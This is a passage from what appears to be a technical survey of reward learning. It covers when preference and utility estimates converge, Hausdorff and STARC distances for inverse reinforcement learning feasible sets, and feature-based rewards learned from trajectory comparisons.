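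On an unbounded range, the disagreement can instead move off to infinity. Suppose a labeller prefers larger numbers up to n and smaller numbers beyond n. As n grows, this preference converges to "larger is better" in the closed sense, although the Hausdorff distance between the two is infinite for every n.

### Estimates that fit every answer and still fail

Suppose the labeller prefers larger numbers and has compared the 11 options 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 in all 55 pairs. The 2021 supplement to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* shows how to build a utility function that fits every answer but is almost useless. At the 11 options, its values are between −0.5 and 0.5 and in the correct order. Between each option and the next, it rises in a straight line to 1, falls to −1, and returns to the value at the next option.

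Every number from 0 to 1 is now close to both a peak and a trough. So for any pair (x, y), the estimate ranks a peak near x above a trough near y. The estimate is less than 0.1 from total indifference and 0.69 from the true preference. With 101 options and 5,050 answers, the same construction gives an estimate 0.71 from the true preference, so the additional answers have not brought it closer. As the compared options fill the range, these estimates converge to total indifference, whatever the true preference is.

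These zigzag functions are all continuous. If the learner had the answers for a dense set of options all at once (a set with members arbitrarily close to every option), continuity would be enough to determine the true preference. But any finite number of answers leaves gaps between the options compared, and continuity alone doesn't limit how much a function can vary within a gap.

### What makes the estimates converge

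Continuity is still necessary. It means that if x is strictly better than y, then every option close enough to x is strictly better than every option close enough to y, so an answer about one pair is informative about nearby pairs. The options the learner asks about must also become dense in the set of all options, and the learner must eventually compare every two of them. Otherwise the answers could leave the labeller's preferences in some region unconstrained.

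The next condition, local strictness, limits indifference. A labeller who has to pick one option may pick x even if y is just as good, so the choice shows only that x is at least as good as y. Any set of answers is therefore consistent with indifference between all the options. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the one near x is strictly better than the one near y. This rules out whole regions of equally good options. If two locally strict preferences differ, there are two small regions such that one preference ranks everything in the first region above everything in the second, and the other does the reverse. Once the queries are dense enough, one of them compares an option from the first region with an option from the second, and the answer eliminates one of the two preferences.

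Finally, the class of permitted preferences must be closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence in the class also belongs to it. The zigzag preferences are all locally strict, but their limit, total indifference, is not. The class of all locally strict preferences is therefore not closed, which is why the example fails.

Under these conditions, Theorem 1 of Chambers and colleagues guarantees that the estimates converge to the true preference, whichever fitting preference the learner selects after each answer. The space of all continuous preferences is compact, so any closed class within it is too. Each new answer can only remove preferences from the compatible set, and by the argument about the two regions, only the true preference is never removed. Nested compact sets with a single common member must shrink to that member. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and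 Lambert, 2017), an early version of the paper, gives a worst-case form of this result for monotone preferences, in which the largest distance between any two compatible preferences goes to zero.

Several familiar classes qualify, including the expected-utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes, leaving out total indifference, and the strictly monotone preferences, for which more of every good is always better. Strictly monotone preferences are locally strict because adding a little of everything to x and removing a little of everything from y breaks any tie between them. To make this class closed, Chambers and colleagues also have to weaken transitivity slightly. In an example due to Grodal, the indifference curves of a sequence of transitive preferences squeeze together at one point, and indifference is no longer transitive in the limit.

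A third class contains utility functions that increase with the amount of each good at a rate between two fixed positive limits. An upper limit alone would not exclude zigzag functions, because dividing one by 1,000 makes it almost flat without changing any answer.

### How far one answer reaches

With a monotone preference, one answer settles many comparisons. If the labeller prefers x to y, then any option with at least as much of everything as x is at least as good as any option with no more of anything than y.

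This gives an explicit bound on the error. Let each option consist of two numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose the labeller has ranked all the options on a grid with spacing h, without ties. Take any monotone preference that fits the answers and ranks x at least as high as y. If we round both numbers in x up to the grid and both numbers in y down, the preference still ranks the rounded x at least as high as the rounded y. Both rounded options are on the grid, so the labeller must have ranked them the same way, and every other preference that fits the answers must do so too. Rounding moves each of the four numbers by at most h, so any two fitting preferences are at most 2h apart.

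| Spacing h | Options on the grid | Queries chosen in advance | Queries chosen one at a time, at most | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 7,260 | 720 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 441 | 97,020 | 3,458 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 52,025,100 | 126,431 | 0.02 |

Without monotonicity, zigzags are possible again. For example, if the labeller ranks options by the sum of their two numbers, the distance can approach 1, the maximum for this space, no matter how fine the grid is.

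In a finite problem, every option is isolated, so every preference is trivially continuous. None is locally strict, because the only option close to x is x itself, which can't be strictly better than itself. Comparing two options gives information about a third only through transitivity. Neighbours in the ranking can therefore differ in reward by almost the whole range, which is why one missing query could leave an error of half the range. On the grid, every option the labeller hasn't judged is close to some that they have. If the true reward is the average of the two numbers, choosing between two options according to any monotone preference that fits the labeller's answers loses at most 2h.

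The contrast comes partly from how we measure the error. The finite result concerned the distance between reward functions, and that distance can also stay at half the range in the continuous problem. A monotone reward function can rise from almost 0 to almost 1 along a curve that runs between the grid options. This curve can cross the labeller's indifference curve without contradicting any answer, so the function ranks a few options between the two curves in the wrong order by nearly the whole range. A limit on steepness prevents this. If no permitted reward function can change by more than κ per unit of distance, every function that fits the answers is within about 2.8κh of one with the correct order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* makes this type of assumption in its theory of reward models, requiring the true reward to be Hölder smooth, which limits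 how much it can differ between nearby options.

### Noisy answers

If the labeller makes mistakes, there may be no permitted preference that fits all the answers. Chambers and colleagues then draw the pairs at random and use what they call the Kemeny-minimising estimator, which selects the permitted preference that contradicts the fewest answers. It converges to the true preference in probability if the labeller picks the better option more than half the time, the pairs are drawn from every region, and exact ties have probability zero. Where another preference disagrees with the true one, it contradicts the labeller more often than it agrees, so with enough answers the true preference contradicts fewer of them.

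The chance of a mistake can vary from pair to pair in almost any way, and the learner doesn't need to know what it is. The learner also doesn't have to repeat queries, as it did in the finite Bradley-Terry problem, because mistakes average out over similar pairs.

To find out how many answers this takes, suppose the options are gambles over d prizes and the labeller's preference follows expected utility. If the utilities of the prizes are scaled to sum to zero and their squares to sum to one, each preference corresponds to one vector, and the error η is the distance between two such vectors. The labeller's chance of picking the better gamble must exceed 1/2 by at least a constant times the k-th power of the difference in expected utility. A labeller with a fixed error rate has k = 0, and a logistic response model has k = 1.

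Let r(η) be the smallest drop in the expected share of matching answers when the learner replaces the true preference with one at least η away. Theorem 3 bounds the number of answers needed, with a failure probability of δ, by a multiple of log(1/δ)/r(η)². It requires the class to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of answers a class can fit, and expected-utility preferences satisfy this. The proof of the rate then bounds r(η) from below:

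1. If two preferences are η apart, there are two balls of gambles, each with a radius proportional to η², such that the preferences rank the balls in opposite orders.
2. Gambles over d prizes have d − 1 dimensions, so a random gamble falls in a given ball with probability proportional to η^(2(d−1)). For a random pair to fall in the two balls, the probability is proportional to η^(4(d−1)).
3. The expected utilities of gambles from the two balls differ by at least a multiple of η², so the labeller's advantage over guessing is at least a multiple of η^(2k).

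Multiplying the last two quantities and squaring the result gives a bound of order

log(1/δ) / η^(8(d−1)+4k)

answers. With three prizes and a fixed error rate, this is log(1/δ)/η¹⁶, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 65,536. With logistic answers, the exponent is 20 and the factor is more than a million.

The actual requirement is far lower, because the proof counts only the pairs in the two balls. With three prizes, the difference between two gambles is an arrow in a plane. Each preference divides the plane with a straight line and ranks the first gamble higher if the arrow points to one side. Two preferences disagree about all arrows between their lines, and the share of such arrows is proportional to η. So r(η) is proportional to η for a fixed error rate and to η² for logistic answers. Theorem 3 then gives bounds of order 1/η² and 1/η⁴, so halving the error takes 4 times as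 many answers in the first case and 16 times as many in the second.

### From preferences to utilities

Even if the estimated preference is exactly right, the estimated utility can be useless. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example with expected utilities. Suppose three prizes have true utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner scales its estimates so that their squares add up to one. Utilities of 0.572, 0.577 and 0.582 satisfy this (up to rounding) and rank all gambles correctly. If the learner keeps shrinking the differences toward zero in equal proportion, the ranking stays correct but the utilities converge to a constant, which represents total indifference.

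For gambles over money, fixing the utility of the lowest amount at 0 and of the highest at 1 solves the problem. As in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's construction, the utility of any other amount x is then the probability p for which x is exactly as good as a gamble that pays the highest amount with probability p and the lowest otherwise. Suppose the preferences converge but the estimated utilities of x approach a wrong value q. By closed convergence, the labeller would be indifferent between x and the gamble with probability q, as well as the one with probability p. This is impossible, because a higher chance of the highest amount is strictly better. The theorem also covers payments that depend on uncertain events, where the learner can also recover the labeller's beliefs about those events.

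Another suitable utility is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the labeller considers as good as a given gamble. Theorem 3 of *Recovering Utility* similarly takes the utility of an option made up of d numbers to be the number u for which the labeller is indifferent between that option and one with u in every position. If the same limit on steepness applies to all these utilities, the theorem gives an error of order n^(−1/(2d)) after n noisy answers. However, the proof multiplies the volumes of two regions, each proportional to the d-th power of the error, and this supports only n^(−1/(4d)). For d = 2, halving the error takes 256 times as many answers at this slower rate, compared with 16 at the stated rate. The theorem also assumes that the labeller picks the better option with a probability at least a fixed margin above 1/2, however similar the options are, which isn't true of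 Bradley-Terry labellers.

*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) models the noise explicitly by adding a random error to each gamble's expected utility, and estimates the utility function and the size of the errors together. The utility function could have infinitely many shapes, but if every gamble has finitely many outcomes, some function made of straight segments fits the data as well as any other. Finding the best fit is then a finite convex optimisation problem, and the paper proves error bounds and convergence rates for the result. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) measures the remaining uncertainty as the distance between the largest and smallest utility functions that fit the answers. In its simulations, this distance falls as the number of queries grows.

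## Distances between sets of rewards, as used for demonstrations

The Hausdorff distance came into reward learning from work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches an expert act and infers which reward function the expert is maximising. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so demonstrations, like comparisons, are consistent with a set of reward functions. Researchers have spent longer on how to measure errors in these sets for demonstrations than for comparisons. Metelli, who co-wrote the preference papers by Drago and colleagues, took part in much of the work on demonstrations.

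### The rewards that explain an expert

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set in 2000. A reward function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, so that in no state and at no stage would another action have a higher expected return. For a finite environment with H stages, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

r(h, s, a) = V(h, s) − Σ p(s′ | h, s, a) V(h + 1, s′) − A(h, s, a)

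where p gives the probabilities of the next state s′. V can be any function that is zero after the last stage. A is zero for every action the expert takes and zero or positive for the others. The terms with V are a form of potential shaping, and A is the return an agent would lose by deviating from the expert once.

In the four-option problem, an expert who picks a shows only that none of b, c and d is worth more than a. Noiseless answers to the three queries that involve a give the same information, if ties are allowed. The demonstration gives no information about the order of b, c and d, and all four options could be worth the same.

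### From one target reward to the whole set

Most earlier algorithms used some rule to select a single feasible reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead studied how well a learner can estimate the whole set. The learner must estimate the expert's policy and the transition probabilities from samples, and an error in either changes the estimated set. They informally describe the closeness of two sets using the Hausdorff distance, but their formal criterion is weaker. It fixes one target reward in each set and requires only those two rewards to have a close match in the other set.

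Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the requirement for every member of both the estimated set and the set of possible true rewards. They call its two halves "recall" and "precision". Recall means that the estimated set captures every possible true reward, and precision means that every reward in the estimated set is close to a possible true reward. An estimated set containing all reward functions would have perfect recall but poor precision.

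Metelli and colleagues (2023) then made the Hausdorff distance itself the criterion. If R is the true feasible set and R̂ the estimate, an algorithm is accurate if

P( H(R, R̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The distance between two individual rewards is again their largest difference, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The definition allows any ε below 2, but the distance between two sets never exceeds 1, because a reward of zero everywhere is always feasible. This is half the range, as with noiseless comparisons.

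### Why the whole set takes more data

To see how an estimation error moves the set, take a feasible reward and keep its V and A but replace the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. The result is feasible for the estimated problem. Suppose an action at the first stage leads to one of two states with equal probability, but the learner estimates 60% and 40%. If V differs between these states by 1, the reward for the action changes by 0.1. With H stages left, V can differ by up to about 2H, so the same estimation error can change the reward by up to about 0.2H. (The new reward may leave the permitted range, in which case Metelli and colleagues shrink it slightly, which at most doubles the error.)

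The learner therefore needs transition probabilities accurate to about ε/H, which takes on the order of H²/ε² samples for each action in each state at each stage. There are HSA such combinations, which gives H³SA/ε². The remaining factor depends on how many quantities the learner must estimate at once. For one target reward, V is fixed and only the average of V over the next states matters. The Hausdorff distance covers every feasible reward and so every V, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution over S possible next states, which adds a term proportional to S to this factor.

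Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove that no algorithm can avoid these costs. In the worst case, the expected number of samples is at least of order

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

even if the learner already knows the expert's policy and can sample any action in any state. Two families of problems produce the two terms. In one, a single action is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a good state, and the learner has to find out which. In the other, each action slightly raises the probability of half the next states and lowers that of the other half, so there are exponentially many patterns to tell apart. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, the learner can pool its samples and H³ becomes H².

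With 10 states, 5 actions, 12 stages, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the explicit bound is about 32,000 samples. With 100 states it is about 1.8 million, or 58 times as many.

This analysis assumes that the learner can give each action its own reward, so a small change in the rewards can offset an error in the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that rewards can depend only on the state. One action leads to state x with probability 0.501 and to state y otherwise, another leads to each with probability 0.5, and the expert chooses the first. This choice implies that x is worth at least as much as y. If the learner estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, it concludes that y is worth at least as much as x, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of rewards is 1, the maximum. Metelli and colleagues (2023) find similar jumps when the reward must be the same at every stage, or when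 the expert's action must beat the others by a minimum margin.

Later work questions whether the whole feasible set is a sensible target. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the number of states even in linear environments, where ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) adds that no algorithm can output an infinite set, which makes the feasible set a "mere theoretical tool". It also points out that the framework treats every reward outside the set as equally wrong, and proposes measuring how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations instead.

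### What a small distance guarantees

A Hausdorff distance of at most ε guarantees that every true candidate has an estimate within ε and every estimate has a true candidate within ε. It doesn't guarantee that the reward an algorithm picks from the estimated set is close to the expert's actual reward.

Suppose the expert picks a from the four options and the learner observes this without error. The true set and the estimated set then both contain every combination of rewards between 0 and 1 in which a is at least as good as the rest, so the distance between them is zero. The true rewards of a, b, c and d are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, but the learner may select 0.5 for all four, which makes every choice optimal. An agent trained on this reward might pick d and lose 0.8. If the learner instead selects 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the agent picks a and loses nothing, but if a becomes unavailable, it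 picks d instead of b and loses 0.5.

By the triangle inequality, a reward selected under a Hausdorff guarantee of ε can still be wrong by up to ε + D, where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the true set. More samples reduce ε but not D. For the demonstration, D is the entire reward range, because rewards of 0 for every option and 1 for every option are both feasible. After all six Bradley-Terry answers, D is only 0.2 and comes entirely from harmless shifts. The guarantee is therefore far more useful for the comparisons than for the demonstration.

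The rule for selecting a reward also matters in practice. Metelli and colleagues (2021) combined their sampling method with four selection rules in 200 randomly generated environments. Picking a feasible reward at random gave better results as the feasible set shrank, but it converged more slowly than the other three rules, which had specific aims such as maximising the gap between the expert's action and the next best. The 2023 paper lists as an open question how the Hausdorff guarantee relates to a reward selected by a specific rule.

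Using the reward in a new environment requires a further assumption. Metelli and colleagues (2021) assume that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one. Removing option a violates this assumption, since many rewards that explain the choice of a don't make b the best remaining option. Demonstrations in several environments can narrow the set of feasible rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner cycle through the available environments, then choose the ones that most reduce its uncertainty. They prove a guarantee for transfer to any transition probabilities, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

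### The loss from planning on a nearby reward

Suppose a learned reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r at every stage, state and action. The expected return of any fixed policy over H stages then differs by at most Hε between the two. Let π be optimal for r and π̂ optimal for r̂, and write J(π, r) for the expected return of π under r. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π, r) − J(π̂, r) = [J(π, r) − J(π, r̂)] + [J(π, r̂) − J(π̂, r̂)] + [J(π̂, r̂) − J(π̂, r)]

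The first and last brackets are each at most Hε. The middle one is at most zero because π̂ is optimal for r̂, so the total loss is at most 2Hε.

This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose each of five stages offers two options with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learned reward is 0.5 for both. The error is 0.1 everywhere, and every policy is optimal for the learned reward, including the one that always takes the worse option. That policy loses 0.2 per stage and 1 in total, which equals the bound of 2 × 5 × 0.1.

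Metelli and colleagues (2023) use this argument to turn a guarantee about rewards into one about policies. If the Hausdorff distance is ε, then for each true candidate the estimated set contains a reward whose optimal policies lose at most 2Hε. This bound applies to the reward nearest the true candidate, but not necessarily to the one the learner selects. In the example with two identical sets, ε is zero and the matching reward leads to no loss, but a policy that is optimal for the constant reward can lose 0.8.

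### Pairing rewards instead of finding the nearest

The Hausdorff distance compares each reward with the nearest reward in the other set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, instead fix the pairs in advance. They treat the formula for feasible rewards as a mapping from each choice of V and A to a reward, with one mapping for the true problem and another for the estimated problem. Their distance is the largest difference, over all choices of V and A, between the two rewards that come from the same choice.

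The mapping-based distance is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, because the Hausdorff distance uses the nearest reward, and the reward with the same V and A is one candidate. It can be larger. Suppose an action at the first of two stages always leads to a state u, but the learner believes it leads to v, and we measure only the reward for this first step. Raising or lowering V at the start can give that step any reward in either problem, so the Hausdorff distance is zero. Now fix V at 1 for the start, 1 for u and 0 for v, and set A to zero. The true mapping gives the step a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and the estimated one gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the mapping-based distance is positive because of the error in the transition probabilities.

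With the mapping, the learner also knows which estimate corresponds to which true candidate. Someone who wants a feasible reward with a particular V and A can compute it from the estimated mapping and know that it is close to the right one. But demonstrations don't reveal the V and A of the expert's own reward. Even if the estimate is perfect, so that the mapping-based distance is zero, the learner can still choose V and A that make the reward zero everywhere.

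Zhao and colleagues also compare two single rewards differently, using expected future returns averaged over the states that a given policy visits. They don't use the largest difference over all states because it is impossible to control when some states are almost unreachable and the learner can gather data only by acting in the environment. Lindner and colleagues had already moved from rewards to returns, but their distance is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy, however wrong its estimates of the transition probabilities are. This is because A alone determines which actions are optimal, so rewards with the same A have the same optimal policies in both problems. Zhao and colleagues add that Lindner and colleagues left a factor of S out of their sample count because they didn't require the estimate to hold for all rewards at once.

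Their algorithm underestimates rewards by subtracting a penalty that is larger where data are scarce. This halves the bound on the planning loss. If r̂ never exceeds r, a policy's true return is at least its return under r̂, so the last bracket in the derivation is at most zero and the loss is at most Hε.

### Data that leave parts of the environment unseen

A learner with a fixed dataset can't explore. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, first relax the definition of a feasible reward, so that the expert's policy needs to be optimal only from the starting states and its actions in states it never reaches don't matter. Even then, the feasible set depends on transitions that may never occur in the data, and no amount of such data determines it. They therefore estimate a subset and a superset of the feasible set. The subset contains the rewards that are feasible under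 every transition model consistent with the data, and the superset contains those that are feasible under at least one.

They don't limit the size of rewards, so multiplying a reward by a million keeps it feasible and ordinary distances between sets can be infinite. To prevent this, they divide by the largest reward in either function:

d∞(r, r̂) = (1/M) Σₕ maxₛ,ₐ |r(h, s, a) − r̂(h, s, a)|

where M is the larger of the two functions' largest absolute rewards. Multiplying both functions by the same number now leaves the distance unchanged, and it never exceeds 2H. The loss from planning on r̂, also divided by M, is at most 2d∞. The price is that the triangle inequality holds only in a weaker form.

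A second version, d, weights each difference by how often the data contain that state and action, and uses the largest difference only where there are no data. It is easier to estimate but less informative about rare situations. If some state and action occur at their stage in only 1% of runs, the bound on the planning loss is 200d instead of 2d∞.

Lazzati and colleagues also construct an outer and an inner estimate of the true set. With high probability, however few the samples, the outer estimate contains the true set and the inner estimate lies inside it. Any reward from the inner estimate then makes the expert exactly optimal, whereas a Hausdorff guarantee alone would allow every estimated reward to be slightly wrong.

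### Demonstrators who are not optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert with several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how much return they lose compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their limits. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, and returns are averages over time, so no loss can exceed 1.

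Only the precision half of the Hausdorff criterion makes sense here, which requires every remaining reward to be close to one that makes the best policy optimal. The other half would require every reward that makes the best policy optimal to be close to a remaining one, but the learner is right to discard some of those rewards. Suppose a demonstrator picks a and b equally often. With the true rewards rescaled to 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, this demonstrator loses 0.075 on average. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for everything else also makes a optimal, but the demonstrator would lose 0.5 under it, so a declared limit of 0.075 rules it out.

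Kim and colleagues measure this by maximum suboptimality, the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any remaining reward. If it shrinks to zero, so does the one-sided Hausdorff distance from the remaining set to the set of rewards that make this policy optimal. The maximum suboptimality in the example is 0.15, because the limit of 0.075 allows b to be worth up to 0.15 more than a.

Their first bound on this quantity is short to prove. Let d and d\* be the shares of time that a demonstrator and the optimal policy spend on each state and action, and let ε be the demonstrator's limit. Under any remaining reward, the demonstrator loses at most ε, and the optimal policy earns at most ‖d − d\*‖₁ less than the demonstrator, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The optimal policy therefore loses at most

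‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

The same holds for any mixture of demonstrators. For the demonstrator who splits between a and b, the bound is 1 + 0.075, which gives no information because it exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound is informative only if some mixture comes close to the optimal policy.

A second theorem replaces this requirement with coverage. It guarantees a maximum suboptimality of δ if, for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, some demonstrator near its limit contradicts that reward. The stated condition is very demanding because the optimal policy must score higher than that demonstrator under that reward. If the reward is zero except on a step that the optimal policy never takes, where it is positive, the optimal policy scores zero and can't meet the condition. δ must therefore be at least the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such a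 step. In the four-option problem that share is 1, so the theorem is uninformative.

Kim and colleagues also compare their method with fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to ranked demonstrations. They construct datasets for which their first bound is arbitrarily small but, whichever reward is fitted, its optimal policy still loses at least a fixed amount.

### Ignoring differences that change no decision

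All the distances so far can be large between rewards that rank every policy identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that Euclidean distance has this problem and can also be small between rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it arbitrarily far away without changing any decision, and a reward close to zero is arbitrarily close to its negative.

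STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that standardise the rewards before comparing them:

1. Replace each reward with a representative that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by how they spread an action's average reward over the next states.
2. Divide the representative by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

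The STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, and that any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. An earlier distance, EPIC, is also unchanged by shaping and rescaling, but it gives neither bound under their definition of the loss. STARC, unlike EPIC, depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards can be at STARC distance zero in one environment and far apart in another.

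Standardising makes small errors matter more when the true reward is nearly constant. In the four-option problem, the first step subtracts the mean, which turns the true rewards into 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. This representative has size 0.58, measured as the square root of its sum of squares. If we halve the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, an error of at most ε per option produces a STARC distance of at most about 3.4ε. If the options differed by only a tenth as much, the limit would be about 34ε. A bound on the largest difference therefore gives a useful bound on the STARC distance only for rewards that aren't close to constant.

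### Four estimates of the same rewards

The following table compares four estimates with the true rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The third column uses the normalisation of Lazzati and colleagues. The fourth gives the loss of option a under the estimate, rescaled to add up to 1 as Kim and colleagues require. The last column shows how much true reward an agent could lose by choosing the option that the estimate ranks highest.

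| Estimate for a, b, c, d | Largest difference | d∞ | Loss of a under the estimate | STARC | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.50 | up to 0.8 |
| 0.46, 0.49, 0.51, 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.8 |

The largest difference ranks the constant estimate best and the first estimate worst, although the first is the true reward divided by five. The normalisation used by Lazzati and colleagues does not change this order, because it cancels a factor only if both rewards share it. STARC ranks the scaled copy first and the estimate with the reversed order last. It ranks the second estimate below the constant one, even though the second leads to the right choice, because STARC considers all pairs of policies and the second estimate gets several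 of them wrong.

Nearly every estimate passes by the measure in the fourth column. That column shows how badly the best option does under the estimated reward, not how badly the option ranked highest by the estimate does under the true reward. When rewards are almost equal, the first loss is tiny whatever their order.

The distance between two sets of rewards can also depend on how we measure the distance between single rewards. The first three estimates all belong to the feasible set of an expert who picks a. The fourth, the reversed rewards, doesn't, but changing each option's reward by at most 0.04 is enough to make all four options worth 0.5 or slightly less, with a among the best. An estimated set that contained the reversed rewards could therefore have a Hausdorff distance of only 0.04 from the true set. If we used STARC as the distance between single rewards, the Hausdorff distance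 would be at least 0.5.

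## Rewards built from a few known features: acting on what remains and choosing the next query

In most of the finite problems so far, every state and action could have its own reward, so the number of unknowns grew with the environment. Roboticists often assume instead that they know which features of behaviour matter, such as a robot's distance from a person, but not how much each one matters. The reward is then a weighted sum:

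r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

The learner knows the features φ and has to find their k weights, w. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives a list of totals, Φ. Multiplying each total by its weight and summing the results gives the return, w · Φ. With eight features there are eight unknowns, whether the environment has ten states or a million. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, point out that the features can be complicated, such as the outputs of a neural network. But if the labeller cares about something the features leave out, no choice of weights can express it.

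### Each noiseless answer removes a half-space

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and the only features are its clearance from a laptop and its clearance from a person. The labeller compares two routes, A and B, whose feature totals differ by d = Φ(A) − Φ(B). A noiseless labeller who prefers A reveals that w · d ≥ 0.

Each pair of weights is a point in a plane, with the laptop's weight on the horizontal axis and the person's on the vertical axis. The points where w · d = 0 form a line through the origin, at right angles to the arrow d. The answer keeps only the half of the plane that d points into.

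Let the true weights be 0.6 for the laptop and 0.8 for the person. In the first query, A has one more unit of clearance from the laptop than B and one unit less from the person, so d = (1, −1). A's return is 0.2 lower and the labeller prefers B, so the person's weight is at least as large as the laptop's. In the second query, d = (2, −1). A's return is 0.4 higher and the labeller prefers A, so the person's weight is at most twice the laptop's. The remaining weights form a wedge with its tip at the origin. If no weight may exceed 1, the wedge becomes a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1).

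Another answer helps only if its line cuts through the wedge. A learner that can construct any pair of routes can halve the wedge's angle with each query, from 18° to less than 0.02° after ten more, but no finite number of such answers can narrow it to a single direction. A finite environment has only finitely many difference vectors, so part of the wedge can remain even after every possible query.

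With three features, the boundaries are planes through the origin and the remaining weights form a cone, like a pyramid that extends forever from its tip. Upper and lower limits on the weights cut the cone down to a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, describe partly known utilities over gambles as cones of this kind. They also use data from an experiment where 44 students answered 42 questions about survival by naming the guaranteed number of years that was as good as a 50:50 gamble between two others. Such an answer is an equation, so it keeps only the weights on the boundary rather than a whole half-space.

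The tip of the cone is a problem because weights of zero satisfy every inequality. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues add trajectory comparisons to a learning problem as linear constraints, without assuming a particular response model. To avoid the zero reward, they suggest choosing the compatible reward with the largest gap between an expert's policy and a poor one, such as one that acts at random.

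### When exact probabilities determine the weights

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an exactly known probability p again gives an equation:

w · d = log(p / (1 − p))

For two features, this keeps a single line, which usually doesn't pass through the origin. The labeller prefers A with probability 0.450 in the first coffee query and 0.599 in the second, so

w₁ − w₂ = −0.2
2w₁ − w₂ = 0.4

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.6, and then w₂ = 0.8. The same two queries left a wedge of possible weights when answers were noiseless, but now they determine the weights exactly.

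If the weights are unconstrained, k weights are identifiable exactly when k of the difference vectors are linearly independent. Queries with differences (1, −1) and (2, −2) fail this condition because they give the same equation twice. The learner could then add any number to both weights without changing an answer. This wouldn't matter if every route that gained clearance from one obstacle lost as much from the other, but it would in a larger room, where one route could be farther from both obstacles than another.

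The finite problem without features is a special case with one feature for each of the HSA options. In this case, the differences span only H(SA − 1) of the HSA dimensions, and the missing H dimensions are the free constants, one for each stage.

### Choosing an output instead of a reward

When the answers leave many weights, most algorithms pick one compatible reward and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, propose choosing the final output directly. An output x might be a policy, a prediction or a reward function. The user supplies a loss L(r, x), the cost of using x if r is the true reward, and the learner chooses

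x\* = the x that minimises max L(r, x), with r ranging over the compatible set

The worst-case loss of x\* measures how far the feedback falls short of what the task requires. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the feedback.

By contrast, the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no. Suppose the data are compatible with two rewards. Under the first, option a is worth 1 and option b is worth 0. Under the second, a is worth 0.9 and b is worth 1. The data fail the test because the best option differs between the two rewards, yet always choosing a loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli give this example and recommend mixing a and b with equal probability, but that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture picks a about 91% of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

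### The centre of the compatible set

If the output is a reward and the loss is a distance, x\* is the Chebyshev centre of the compatible set, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set. The ball's radius is the guaranteed error.

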